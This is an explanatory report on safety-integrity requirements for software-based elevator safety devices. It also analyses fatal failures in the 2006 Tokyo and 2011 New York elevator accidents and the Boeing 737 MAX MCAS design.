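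Once a device met all the requirements, designers no longer had to consider that it might fail. ISO repeated this rule in 2017. Safety therefore depends heavily on the tables being right, because designers who rely on the rule will not add further protection in case the device fails.

In 2014, EN 81-20 and EN 81-50 replaced the older European standard. The international counterpart for software is ISO 22201-1, first published in 2009 and revised in 2017 as *Lifts (elevators), escalators and moving walks*. According to Raja and Ng's *PESSRA in Lifts and Escalators*, the standard assigns a safety integrity level (SIL) to each of 51 protective functions and defines 18 safe states. One safe state is a motor without power, and another is a car that can move only slowly over a limited distance. The SIL varies by function.

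| What the function detects | SIL |
|---|---|
| Someone has pressed an emergency stop switch | 3 |
| The governor's rope has gone slack | 3 |
| The car is going too fast | 2 |
| The car is not slowing enough near the end of the shaft | 2 |
| The safety gear has gripped the rails | 1 |
| The car has gone past its final limit | 1 |

The differences make sense given what else protects people in each case. A stop switch may be the only thing protecting a mechanic standing under the car. Once the safety gear has gripped the rails, its wedges hold the car, and the electrical function only has to stop the motor from pulling against them.

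ISO left the fail-safe principle out of this standard because it considers the principle useful for fairly simple devices whose ways of failing are well known, but inappropriate for the range of complexity that the standard covers. A designer can work out what happens when a wire breaks or touches another wire, but a processor can fail in more ways than anyone can list, and in some of them it will keep signalling that the doors are closed. A maker who replaces switches with software can therefore no longer argue that nearly every fault stops the car, and has to show instead that dangerous faults are rare or that the device detects them quickly.

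### Integrity levels in numbers

The first part of IEC 61508 gives the bands for each SIL in two tables. One covers functions needed no more than once a year and limits the probability that the function fails when needed. The other covers functions used more often or continuously and limits the rate of dangerous failures per hour. PR electronics, a vendor, reproduces both tables on a poster.

| SIL | Probability of failure when needed (low demand) | Dangerous failures per hour (high demand) |
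|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The columns differ by a factor of 10,000 mainly because of their units, since a year has 8,760 hours. Suppose a device develops hidden dangerous failures at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is SIL 3 in the right-hand column. If a yearly test finds and repairs them, a failure stays hidden for half a year on average. The chance that the device is broken when someone needs it is then about 5 × 10⁻⁸ × 4,380, or 2 × 10⁻⁴, which is also SIL 3. If nobody tests the device for twenty years, the average chance rises to about 4 × 10⁻³, which is only SIL 2.

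Raja and Ng work through an example of how to choose a level. They suppose that an elevator makes an uncontrolled movement once in five years, or 0.2 times a year, and that each such movement has a 0.01 chance of killing someone. Without further protection, the rate of fatal accidents is

0.2 × 0.01 = 2 × 10⁻³ per year,

or two in a thousand years. They take 10⁻⁵ per year as tolerable. The protective function may therefore fail with a probability of at most

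10⁻⁵ ÷ (2 × 10⁻³) = 5 × 10⁻³,

or once in 200 uncontrolled movements. This value lies in the SIL 2 band.

A SIL 2 label alone would not be enough, so the maker has to meet the calculated figure itself. A function at the weak end of the SIL 2 band fails one time in a hundred, which would leave 2 × 10⁻⁵ fatal accidents a year, twice the tolerable rate. The required SIL also depends heavily on what rate counts as tolerable. For functions missing from its table, ISO limits the frequency of the worst outcome of any single hazard scenario to 5 × 10⁻⁷ per year. With that limit, the same elevator would need a failure probability of 2.5 × 10⁻⁴, which is SIL 3.

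ISO also excludes SIL 4 for elevators because it is difficult to achieve and to maintain over the life of a device. If an analysis shows that SIL 4 is needed, designers should make the elevator inherently safer or add another layer of protection. If they can do neither, they can divide the task among several sufficiently independent devices.

### Getting a device approved

In a type examination, an approved body examines the design of a software-based safety device and certifies the design for every unit built to it. Raja and Ng explain that the body can be an accredited third party or a manufacturer whose quality system a national authority has approved. The body receives one bare circuit board, one with its components fitted, and descriptions of the software's structure, its data and its interaction with the hardware. The examiners expose the boards to vibration, bumps and temperature changes,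 and check how the software works and how its developers designed it.

Type examination can find a mistake before it reaches thousands of buildings, but it cannot show how mechanics will treat the device afterwards. Mauro, in Elevator World, estimates that an elevator takes about 20 weeks to specify and 20 months to design, and then runs for 20 years. She finds that manufacturers concentrate on the period before the first inspection. She also admits that certifiers must rely on personal judgement where a standard lags behind the technology, so different bodies may apply the rules differently.

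A maker may also want a function that no table lists. European law allows departures from the standards if the maker demonstrates equivalent safety. Liftinstituut describes a method from IEC 61508 for finding the required SIL. Analysts rate how bad the harm could be, how often people are in the danger zone, whether they could get out of the way and how likely the event is. They then use a chart to convert the four ratings into a SIL. Liftinstituut cites TK Elevator's Twin, in which two cars travel independently in one shaft, as a design that only electronics made possible.

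North America has a separate code for this purpose, ASME A17.7/CSA B44.7, first published in 2007. It is performance-based, meaning that it specifies what an elevator must achieve and lets the maker choose how to achieve it. One general requirement is that people must not be able to fall into the shaft. The maker analyses the risks of the new design, shows how it meets each requirement that applies, and collects the reasoning and test results in a compliance document. An accredited certification organisation reviews the document and issues a certificate. The approach resembles the overarching properties proposed for aviation.

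### What Molema finds missing

Molema, who worked as a certification specialist at Liftinstituut, argues in *Why PESSRAL is not PESS* that the European elevator committee borrowed too little from IEC 61508. The title means that a device can comply with the elevator rules without deserving to be called a programmable electronic safety system (PESS). He contrasts the more than 500 pages of IEC 61508 with the 11 pages that EN 81-20 and EN 81-50 devote to the subject.

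His main complaint is that the elevator rules require no calculation. He imagines a maker who uses two very poor relays that each fail one time in ten. Even if their failures are independent, both fail together one time in a hundred. He thinks this arrangement satisfies the rules because it has two channels and can detect its own failures, although the device can no longer act on what it detects once both relays have failed. A calculation under IEC 61508 would have ruled the relays out immediately.

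He also considers the requirement for two channels at SIL 3 crude, because it excludes a single channel whose failures are all safe but permits two channels whose failures are all dangerous. Fixed lists of self-tests have a similar weakness. A maker may have to include a memory check that is irrelevant to the chosen chip, but nobody has to work out whether the tests catch enough of the failures that matter.

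Molema adds that the rules set no interval for a proof test, a periodic test for dangerous failures that the device cannot detect in itself. This is one of his strongest points, because a device that goes twenty years without such a test can drop a whole integrity level. ISO's 2017 standard does define the proof test and requires manufacturers to provide maintenance instructions, but Molema is criticizing the European rules.

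Some of his other points are weaker. He gives SIL 3 the figures that belong to SIL 4. He complains that the rules don't say whether elevators count as low or high demand, and warns that the choice changes the calculated safety by a factor of 10,000. He is right about the ambiguity, since Raja and Ng put most of these devices in the low-demand class, while Molema reports that most certifiers treat them as high demand. But most of that factor comes from comparing a probability with an hourly rate. He also writes that EN 81-20 does not require documentation or structured design. However, the 2005 amendment to its predecessor called for a modular program, a requirements specification, reviews of all specifications, an analysis of how parts can fail, and version control. It gave each of these only a line or two and referred to IEC 61508 for details.

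### Why two identical channels are less safe than they look

Molema's most important example concerns common-cause failures. Two channels that each fail with a probability of 10⁻⁹ would fail together with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ if their failures were independent. He then assumes that 5 percent of a channel's failures have a cause that disables the other one too, a figure he takes from IEC 61508. The shared part alone has a probability of

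0.05 × 10⁻⁹ = 5 × 10⁻¹¹,

which is 50 million times higher than 10⁻¹⁸.

If each channel fails with probability p, and a share β of its failures also disables the other channel, the probability that both fail is about βp + ((1 − β)p)². The first term covers shared failures, and the second covers separate failures that coincide. With β at 5 percent, the formula gives these results.

| Failure probability of one channel | Both, if independent | Both, with 5% shared | Increase |
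|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹ | 10⁻² | 1.4 × 10⁻² | 1.4 times |
| 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ | 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 51 times |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹⁸ | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 50 million times |

The shared failures make little difference for Molema's poor relays, but they account for nearly all of the remaining risk when the channels are good. Adding the second channel makes the system at most 20 times safer, however good the channels are. To do better, engineers have to reduce the shared causes, for example by using different technologies in the two channels or giving each its own power supply.

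Molema lists low supply voltage, heat and a design flaw in the processor as typical shared causes of failure, and objects that the elevator rules neither describe the problem nor require anyone to calculate it. CEN's 2005 tables covered part of the problem by requiring a safe shutdown when the voltage was too high or too low, and an independent check on the processor's clock. They had no comparable requirement for a design flaw shared by two identical processors.

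The 5 percent applies only to hardware. Part 6 of IEC 61508 (IEC, 2010) limits its method for estimating the effect of common-cause failures to hardware-related failures. For mistakes in a program that both channels run, β is 100 percent.

### The case for fixed tables

Elevators vary far less than chemical plants do, so a committee can analyse the danger of a slack governor rope once, with more care than a small manufacturer could, and every manufacturer then has to meet the same level. Molema concedes that this makes products more uniform, but replies that manufacturers who skip the analysis miss what they would have learned about their own designs.

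The tables were also meant to make the new technology easier to adopt. According to Molema, most of the industry had no practical experience with safety software, and companies without it might well find 11 pages easier to follow than 500.

A calculation does not guarantee much either. Mauro, who joined Liftinstituut in 2021, reports in Elevator World that manufacturers often take failure rates from generic data or from assumptions with little scientific support, and that their analyses of how parts fail are often incomplete or missing. She also describes a safety function that takes so long to detect danger and react that the accident has already happened. Its hardware may have an excellent calculated failure rate, yet the function fails every time it is needed. A calculation can expose bad relays, as Molema wants, but not a mistake like this one.

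The accident record does not settle the dispute. Molema knew of no fatal accident involving these devices, but he did not know how many were in service, and he doubted that anyone would hear of every accident and its cause. He suspected that cautious manufacturers and certifiers were doing more than the rules required, which they can stop doing whenever competition gets tougher. Liftinstituut sells certification and courses on IEC 61508, so it has a commercial interest in stricter rules, although this does not affect Molema's arithmetic.

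Tables work well for familiar functions on familiar hardware, but badly for common-cause failures, which depend on the details of a particular design, so a committee cannot foresee them for every product.

### The 2026 standard

In March 2026, ISO published new editions of ISO 8100-1, which covers complete elevators, and ISO 8100-2, which covers calculations and tests of components. Europe has adopted the text in place of EN 81-20 and EN 81-50. The British version, BSI's *Lifts for the transport of persons and goods* (2026), gives June 2029 as the deadline for withdrawing conflicting national standards. In March 2026, Liftinstituut expected a 36-month transition. The new standards apply only to elevators installed after publication, so older rules will govern most elevators for many years.

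The United States and Canada have their own code, ASME A17.1/CSA B44. According to ANSI's *ASME A17.1-2025*, the current edition is the twenty-fourth and dates from 2025. It too applies mainly to new installations. The code's committee added cybersecurity requirements in 2022. ISO added its own in 2026, having excluded malicious interference from its 2017 standard for safety software.

The 2026 standard addresses much of Molema's criticism. ISO has replaced the term PESSRAL with "SIL-rated circuits", revised the requirements for these circuits and changed some of the assigned levels. The standard's second part includes a binding annex of about 20 pages on these circuits. That part also cites the first three parts of IEC 61508 as binding references, along with a standard on the failure rates of electrical components, which makers need for the calculations Molema found missing. The first part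 defines both measures of failure, per demand and per hour. It also defines a "mission time", the maximum time between a component's manufacture and its replacement, which limits how long hidden failures can build up.

These references do not prove that every maker must now follow the full IEC 61508 process, because a standard can cite another for only a few clauses. Neither part's binding references include the IEC 61508 volume with the method for estimating common-cause failures. However, IEC 61508's hardware requirements do include allowing for such failures, so the gap is smaller than in 2005.

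ISO's 2026 standard gives electronics a larger role. It contains requirements for triggering the safety gear electrically, which the classic governor does with a rope and a wheel. In such a design, the wedges still grip the rails mechanically, but an electronic system can control when they do.

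## Two fatal elevator accidents: Tokyo 2006 and New York 2011

An elevator car that leaves a floor with its doors open can crush whoever is in the doorway, as happened in a Tokyo apartment building in 2006 and a New York office building in 2011. In Tokyo the safety chain cut the power as it should, but the brake did not hold the car. In New York investigators found nothing wrong with the brake, but a mechanic had apparently left in place a wire that bypassed the door switches.

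### Tokyo: a brake that could not close

On the evening of 3 June 2006, a 16-year-old student and another resident took two bicycles up in an elevator to the twelfth floor of City Heights Takeshiba, a public housing block in Minato ward. The doors opened, and as the student was getting out, the car rose and trapped him between its floor and the top of the door frame. Firefighters freed him about 50 minutes later, but he died.

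Japan's land and transport ministry (国土交通省) explained the failure in *シティハイツ竹芝エレベーター事故調査報告書* (2009). Springs pressed the brake's two arms, which had friction linings, against a drum, and an electromagnet pushed the arms apart to release the brake. After the accident, the magnet's coil had only about half its proper resistance, probably because of a short circuit. The weakened magnet no longer pushed the arms fully apart, so the linings rubbed against the drum whenever the car moved.

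As the linings wore down, the arms had to close further to grip the drum, which pushed a rod deeper into the magnet. Eventually the rod hit an internal stop that kept the arms from closing any further, leaving a gap of about 0.15 mm between the linings and the drum.

The motor held the car until the doors opened on the twelfth floor. Then the power went off, as designed, and nothing held the car. A counterweight usually balances the car plus about half its rated load, and half the rated load here would be 925 kg. The car carried only two people and two bicycles, so the counterweight was several hundred kilograms heavier and pulled it up. After the rescue, the crew released the rope they had used to secure the machine, and the car rose again and hit the top of the shaft.

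It took very little wear to disable the brake. The linings had lost about 1.5 mm of their original 7.5 mm and had not reached the manufacturer's replacement limit. But the arms were levers, and the rod was 2.8 times as far from the pivot as the linings. The Consumer Safety Investigation Commission, a government body that studied the accident again, gives the calculation in 消費者安全調査委員会's *消費者安全法第24条第３項の規定に基づく事故等原因調査報告書* (2016). Wear of 1.71 mm on one side and 1.46 mm on the other moved the rod by

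(1.71 + 1.46) × 2.8 ≈ 8.9 mm,

while the rod had only about 4 mm to spare. The result is rough, partly because heat had expanded the drum, but the excess is large. A mechanic who measured only the thickness of the linings would have found them acceptable.

### What the mechanics did not know

Mechanics therefore had to check the rod's remaining travel and readjust it in time. The magnet was sealed, so they had to judge the gap between two external parts by eye, to within millimetres, and nothing on the machine marked the place. The commission concluded that the design relied too heavily on the mechanic.

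The manufacturer, Schindler, described the adjustment in its manual but did not give the manual to the ward's housing corporation or to the two firms that took over the maintenance in 2005 and 2006. Neither firm checked the rod's remaining travel or measured the linings. The second firm inspected the elevator four times in the two months before the accident, most recently nine days before it, and recorded no fault in the brake. The yearly price for maintaining this elevator and its neighbour fell from 4.46 million yen in 2003 to 1.21 million in 2006. The commission suspects that the housing corporation had no basis other than price for choosing a firm.

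There had also been a warning in November 2004, when the same elevator stopped with brake trouble. Schindler reported that a gap in the brake magnet had come close to its working limit. A mechanic readjusted the brake, but the report did not record what he had measured or changed. The housing corporation did not tell the next two firms about the elevator's past faults before they signed their contracts.

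Better maintenance might still not have prevented the accident. Nobody could establish when the wear began, and the commission considers it possible that the brake went from working properly to useless very quickly, between inspections. In that case, only a second means of stopping the car could have saved the student, and the elevator had none, because its safety gear could not stop a car moving upwards.

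### The role of software in Tokyo

The ministry found no fault in the controller or its program that could have led to the accident. Its finding about the program relied on information from the police, Schindler and the maintenance firm. Minato ward (港区), which was investigating separately, was still struggling to obtain the program more than two years later, according to its *シティハイツ竹芝エレベーター事故調査 中間報告書（第３次）* (2009). But the physical evidence that the brake was at fault is strong enough without the program.

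Software did make other Schindler elevators in Japan run with open doors. The ministry lists cases in Nagoya in 2004, in Hachioji in April 2006 and in Urayasu a week after the Tokyo accident. Schindler traced all three to program versions from 1993, which could accept a command to open the doors after the motor had started. In Urayasu the car left the eighth floor with its doors partly open, passed the eleventh, where its passengers wanted to get out, and stopped half a metre above the fourteenth. The elevator in the Tokyo accident ran a different program, from 1998, so the ministry ruled out a connection.

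These three cases are typical systematic failures. The same mistake reappeared in different buildings more than ten years after Schindler had supplied the programs. Replacing the program everywhere after the Nagoya incident would have prevented the other two.

Better software could have taken the Minato elevator out of service earlier if the brake had had a sensor, but it could not have made the worn brake grip. After the accident, Schindler fitted brakes of this type with a sensor that stops the elevator when a gap that starts at 3.4 mm has shrunk to 1.9 mm. A controller might also have detected the car drifting and switched the motor back on to hold it, but only by overriding the safety chain.

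### New York: a wire across the door circuit

Suzanne Hart, 41, worked for the advertising agency Young & Rubicam at 285 Madison Avenue. At 9:56 a.m. on 14 December 2011, she was stepping into elevator 9 in the lobby when it accelerated upwards with its doors open. The car trapped her against the shaft wall, and she died at the scene, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Manhattan Elevator Fatality Triggers Suspension* (2012).

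Mechanics from a company called Transel had been working on the building's elevators that morning. One of them bypassed the door switches with a wire, called a jumper, so that colleagues could climb onto the roofs of the cars. Mechanics commonly use jumpers, and industry standards and city rules allow this as long as they remove the wire before passengers use the elevator again. The New York City Department of Investigation and Department of Buildings published their conclusions in *DOI and DOB Issue Findings in Investigation of Fatal Elevator Incident* (2012).

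According to Claims Journal's *Safety Device Was Disabled on New York City Elevator* (2012), the mechanic had overridden the circuit about half an hour before the accident but insisted that he had restored it. The two city departments still concluded that the circuit was "apparently bypassed." Their evidence included interviews, wires from the control room, a forensic examination and a re-creation of the accident. Lobby video also showed two passengers entering just before Hart and pressing buttons, so the car had a command to go up. The investigators found no sign of a program or brake failure, a power surge or faulty wiring. Their conclusion is an inference, but it is well supported because a car with working door switches would have stayed where it was.

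Metro's *Suzanne Hart killed minutes after workers left the elevator* reports that the mechanic had 28 years of experience, so inexperience does not explain the mistake. ABC7 New York reported that inspectors had found no safety concerns in June, but they could not have caught the mistake then because the temporary wire was added months later.

Two further safeguards depended on people following the rules. The workers should have put caution tape across the doorway and called in city inspectors before returning the elevator to service, but they did neither. The buildings commissioner said that these measures would have prevented the death.

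The city suspended the licence of Transel's owner, announced that it would seek to revoke it and passed its findings to the district attorney. It issued 23 violations to Transel, with a minimum penalty of $117,000, and 11 to Young & Rubicam, which owned the building. In the weeks after the accident, inspectors had already checked 658 elevators citywide and issued 135 violations. Transel serviced 370 of these elevators and received 71 of the violations, about one for every five elevators. The other 288 elevators had 64 violations, a slightly higher rate. None of the 658 had a condition like the one that killed Hart, which is unsurprising because a jumper is normally in place only while someone is working.

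The program in New York probably did what its designers intended. Passengers had pressed buttons, and current was flowing through the door circuit, as it does when all the doors are closed. Better software could have helped if the controller had also received the position of the doors from a separate sensor. The door circuit should carry no current while the doors stand open at a floor, so the controller could have detected the contradiction and kept the car from starting. Designers could let mechanics override this check only in a maintenance mode that moves the car slowly. The check would still fail if somebody bypassed the second sensor too.

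### Protection against unintended car movement

After the Tokyo accident, Japan required new elevators to have protection against unintended car movement. This equipment has to stop a car that leaves a floor with its doors open, even if a door switch, the main program or the normal brake has failed. The ministry describes three parts:

- a detector that responds when the car has moved a set distance with the car door or a landing door open
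- a safety program that is independent of the program running the elevator
- an auxiliary brake that is separate from the normal one

When the detector responds, the safety program cuts the power and applies the auxiliary brake. The car has to stop quickly, while the opening is still large enough to be safe. The doorway of the car in Minato was 2.1 metres high, and a car that accelerates at, say, one metre per second squared rises half a metre in the first second and two metres within two seconds.

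The safety program is an example of a guard. The ministry judged that the equipment would have prevented the Tokyo accident and could have stopped the cars with the faulty 1993 programs. It also thought the equipment could have prevented a 2002 death in Hong Kong, where the nuts on a brake spring had worked loose.

The equipment would not necessarily have saved Hart. If the detector reads the door status from the circuit that a mechanic has bypassed, it also registers the doors as closed. One wire would then disable both protections, which is a common-cause failure.

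The commission compares the dates of the requirement, which differ by region. The American code, ASME A17.1, included it in 2000 for elevators that hang from ropes. The code becomes law only where a state adopts it, so North America has no single date. *What's New in ASME A17.1*, a summary by Ontario's safety regulator, TSSA, quotes the code's rule that the local authority sets the effective date. Europe required a duplicated brake in 1998, but not a detector or a separate control circuit. It added the full protection in 2009 and gave countries until June 2011 to withdraw their older standards. Japan amended its rules in 2008, and the amendments took effect on 28 September 2009.

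The building in Minato opened in March 1998, before any of these rules on unintended movement. Japan's rule exempts the roughly 700,000 elevators that already existed when it took effect. In 2016 the commission found that most of them still lacked the protection. Seven manufacturers told it that they had retrofitted less than a tenth of their older elevators, and a national subsidy programme had paid for only about 2,600 retrofits. Owners have to pay for the work and shut the elevator down while it is done, and some older elevators also need a new hoisting machine. A similar accident happened in Ishikawa prefecture in October 2012, three years after the rule took effect.

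### How many people elevators kill

A current count of elevator deaths that separates passengers from mechanics is hard to find. In the United States, an average of six passengers a year died while using elevators at work between 1992 and 2003, according to a 2006 report by the Center to Protect Workers' Rights, cited by Occupational Health & Safety. That figure is more than twenty years old and is not a total. It leaves out passengers who died outside their workplaces, and mechanics killed while installing or repairing elevators, who face different dangers. Hart's death would have counted, but a death like the student's, in an apartment building, would not.

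Local records can be more recent but contain little about causes. Osaka prefecture's list of elevator accidents reported to it in fiscal 2024, *令和６年度特定設備事故届出状況（エレベーター）*, gives the type of building, the victim's age group, the injury and the remedy for each accident. Several entries describe small children whose hands were caught in doors, and the remedy is often a warning sticker. In one case the doors failed to open, and the electronic unit that controls them was replaced. The entry does not record who made the unit or whether the fault was in a component or a program. If the same program failed in another prefecture, a reader could not connect the two cases.

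The records in Minato had similar gaps. The housing corporation logged 43 problems with the two elevators in the three years before the accident but recorded no cause for most of them. The ministry later calculated that the two elevators had broken down about 20 to 90 times as often as elevators under other managers, although it warned that the managers counted problems differently. Since 2008, Japan has required periodic inspection reports to include breakdowns and their probable causes.

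The police held the brake until the criminal trials of people from Schindler and the second maintenance firm ended in acquittals in 2018. By then investigators had cut up the parts and the materials had deteriorated, so Minato ward (港区) gave up its plan to examine them, as it explains in its *シティハイツ竹芝エレベーター事故調査 最終報告書* (2021).

These gaps weaken any claim that a device is safe because nobody has heard of an accident. Molema doubted the clean record of software-based safety devices partly because no guideline existed for reporting elevator crashes. Suppose specialists have a one-in-five chance of learning about a fatal accident and its technical cause. After three such accidents, the chance that they have learned of none is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent. The same caution applies to incident reports by AI companies.

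## The Boeing 737 MAX: software that did what was specified

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, killing 346 people: Lion Air flight 610 on 29 October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019. On both flights a faulty sensor indicated that the aircraft was close to a stall, and a program called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down. MCAS responded to the false readings as its detailed requirements specified, but those requirements were unsafe. Investigators did not trace either crash to a coding mistake.

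### What MCAS was for

In 2011 Airbus was offering a more fuel-efficient rival to the 737. Boeing believed it had no time to design a new aircraft, so it fitted larger engines to the 737. The 737 is a 1960s design that sits low to the ground, so Boeing had to mount the new engines further forward and higher up. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), this changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses lift.

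The problem appeared in a certification test called a wind-up turn, which pilots fly at high speed and a high angle of attack. The control column should resist more as the pilot pulls harder, but on the MAX the resistance slackened. Boeing considered adding small metal vanes to the wings, found that they did not solve the problem, and turned to software.

MCAS ran in the flight control computer. When the flaps were up and the angle of attack was too high, it turned the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Pilots raise and lower the nose mainly with the column, which moves a surface hinged to the back of the stabiliser. They adjust the stabiliser to "trim" the aircraft, so it holds its attitude without anyone pushing or pulling the column. The stabiliser is the larger surface, and if it turns far enough, pulling on the column can no longer keep the nose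 up.

The MAX has an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose. MCAS used only one at a time, alternating between them from flight to flight.

### The two flights

The first 737 MAX to crash, a Lion Air aircraft, received a faulty angle-of-attack sensor during a repair before its second-to-last flight, according to *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigators. The crew of that flight had trouble controlling the nose, as the next crew would, but landed safely. Their entry in the defect log was incomplete, and nobody fixed the fault.

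On the next flight the sensor again read too high. The false reading set off the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and made the displays show wrong airspeeds and altitudes. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS began pushing the nose down. The pilots trimmed the nose back up with electric switches, which reset MCAS. Because the sensor still read too high, MCAS pushed the nose down again. It activated more than 20 times in about six minutes, and the aircraft hit the sea 13 minutes after takeoff with 189 people on board. In a simulator, the Indonesian investigators found that after two uncorrected activations, the column became too heavy to move.

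Nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for a runaway stabiliser to the flight manual. Neither the order nor Boeing's bulletin to pilots mentioned MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, described a weakness in the procedure in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). Pilots could stop the stabiliser by switching off its electric motor, but if they did so before trimming the nose back up, they had to do that by turning a wheel by hand. The wheel became harder to turn as the aircraft flew faster, and the MAX training syllabus did not specifically cover this.

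On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, a sensor again gave a false high reading, and MCAS activated four times. The aircraft crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people on board.

Software was one of several causes. AP's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* reports that Indonesian investigators blamed a combination of design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems. But airliners need to survive a bad repair, and damaged angle-of-attack sensors were not unusual. The House committee cites a count of at least 140 cases on American aircraft since the early 1990s, caused by birds, jetways and other ground equipment.

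### Why one sensor seemed enough

Boeing relied on one sensor because it had rated an unwanted activation of MCAS as "major", two classes below catastrophic. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* quotes the Indonesian investigators' finding that this rating did not fit how the crew actually responded to the repeated activations.

For extreme manoeuvres such as the wind-up turn, Boeing used the next class up, hazardous, which has a limit of 10⁻⁷. To meet this limit it multiplied the probability of a system failure by 10⁻³, the assumed chance that the aircraft would be flying in that part of its range. On this reasoning a much less reliable system is good enough:

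10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that this was not standard practice. In its view, the 10⁻³ figure was meant for choosing flight tests, not for calculating whether a system is safe enough.

FAA rules don't allow any single failure to be catastrophic, so Boeing could not have used the one-sensor design if it had rated the failure catastrophic. Boeing had already built a version of the software with more safeguards for a military tanker. It used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation and stopped when the pilot pulled back on the column.

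### A stronger MCAS with an old safety assessment

The original MCAS for the 737 MAX worked only at high speed and could turn the tail stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees per activation. Then test pilots found that the aircraft also handled badly near a stall at low speed. The stabiliser has less effect at low speed and has to turn further, so Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

Senior managers approved the MCAS redesign on 30 March 2016. A few hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the flight crew manual. An FAA official agreed without knowing about the redesign. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not establish whether the Boeing pilot knew about it.

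Boeing did not update its safety assessment, because it considered high speed the critical case. The international team found no documented safety analysis of any later version of the software, including the one the FAA certified.

A separate Boeing study covered combinations of failures across the whole aircraft. For the angle-of-attack sensors, it included only the worst case, in which one sensor is lost and the other gives a wrong reading. Boeing had already rated that case catastrophic, so it saw no need to revise the study when it added MCAS. As a result, the study never covered MCAS acting on a wrong reading from a single sensor, which happened on both flights.

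The rules for modified aircraft made this easy to overlook because they focus on the parts that have changed and the parts affected by a change. MCAS depended on sensors that were the same as on the previous 737 and that it did not affect, so the rules did not cover this dependence.

### Four seconds

Boeing counted on the crew to stop an unwanted activation. FAA guidance for test flights often allows a pilot one second to recognise a failure and three more to react. MCAS turned the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so in that time it would move

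0.27 × 4 ≈ 1.1 degrees,

which Boeing assumed a pilot could overcome. At the same rate the full 2.5 degrees takes about nine seconds, so a pilot who needed ten would face all of it.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support the four-second pilot response time. The three-second part dates from decades ago, when crews constantly watched their autopilots. It also suits test pilots, who know which failure is coming, better than airline pilots on a routine flight. A NASA study of working airline pilots had measured substantially longer times, even for events the pilots expected.

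Boeing had similar evidence. In its 2012 simulator tests, one test pilot reacted in about four seconds, with help from a colleague. Another took more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing recorded this in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the House committee found no sign that anyone had told the FAA.

The accident crews had to deal with both a moving stabiliser and other alarms set off by the same faulty sensor. Boeing had never tested how pilots would respond to all of those alarms together. It had also judged repeated activations to be no worse than one, because it assumed the crew would fully retrim the aircraft each time.

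In December 2015 a Boeing engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016 another asked what would happen if the sensor data were wrong, and a colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. It did not shut down immediately on either accident flight. The chief project engineer had approved the design without knowing that MCAS relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

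### Where the process failed

In Bloomfield and Rushby's eight steps, the first error was in the description of the environment, where Boeing assumed that crews would react faster than they did. Its hazard analysis relied on that assumption and rated the hazard as too mild, so the safety requirements included neither a second sensor nor a limit on repeated activations. Validation should have caught this, and the 2016 redesign was a reason to repeat the validation. Verification, the seventh step, appears to have worked.

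The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that MCAS violated two of Boeing's internal requirements in the crashes. Boeing required that MCAS not interfere with recovery from a dive and that it have no "objectionable interaction with the piloting of the airplane". The software therefore met its detailed requirements but not the broader ones above them. Boeing could have discovered the conflict by checking the detailed requirements against the broader ones for the case of a failed sensor, but testing the code against the detailed requirements would not have revealed it.

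No method that compares a system only with its specification can show that the specification itself is unsafe. A mathematical proof that MCAS turns the stabiliser whenever the selected sensor reads too high would have held throughout both crashes. Under a higher design assurance level, programmers would have implemented the same dangerous rule more carefully.

Finding the mistake required checking the assumptions about how pilots would react. Boeing could have put ordinary airline crews in a simulator, failed one sensor without warning, let all the alarms sound and measured how long the crews took to respond. The international team recommended tests of this sort, including cases in which pilots do not react as the designers expect. The same approach makes sense for an AI system whose safety depends on a person noticing its mistakes, because good scores on the system's own tests do not show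 whether that person will notice them in time.

### Who checked on the FAA's behalf

US law lets the FAA delegate certification work to qualified people outside the agency. At Boeing, an organisation of about 1,500 people did this work, some of whom could approve documents and confirm compliance on the FAA's behalf while remaining Boeing employees. The FAA office that supervised them had 45 people, 24 of them engineers.

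By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing. It initially kept the safety assessments that covered MCAS, but later delegated those too. In January 2017 it rejected one of them because it needed corrections, and gave Boeing the authority to approve the corrected version. The FAA certified the aircraft two months later.

The Democratic staff who wrote the House committee's report called the FAA's oversight "grossly insufficient". They found that at least four Boeing employees with delegated authority had prepared, reviewed, approved or received the documents containing the ten-second result. No rule required them to pass the result on. The staff also found minutes of a 2013 meeting at which Boeing employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function might lead to more certification work and pilot training. The employees agreed to describe MCAS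 to outsiders as an addition to an older system that also adjusted the stabiliser, and an employee with delegated authority approved the plan.

Boeing replied that it had not hidden MCAS and had repeatedly described it to regulators as new. The staff accepted that the FAA had received information about MCAS. But the information was scattered across many documents and went to different groups. The international team concluded that FAA technical staff could not have learned key details from these documents, such as which signals MCAS used and how far it could move the stabiliser.

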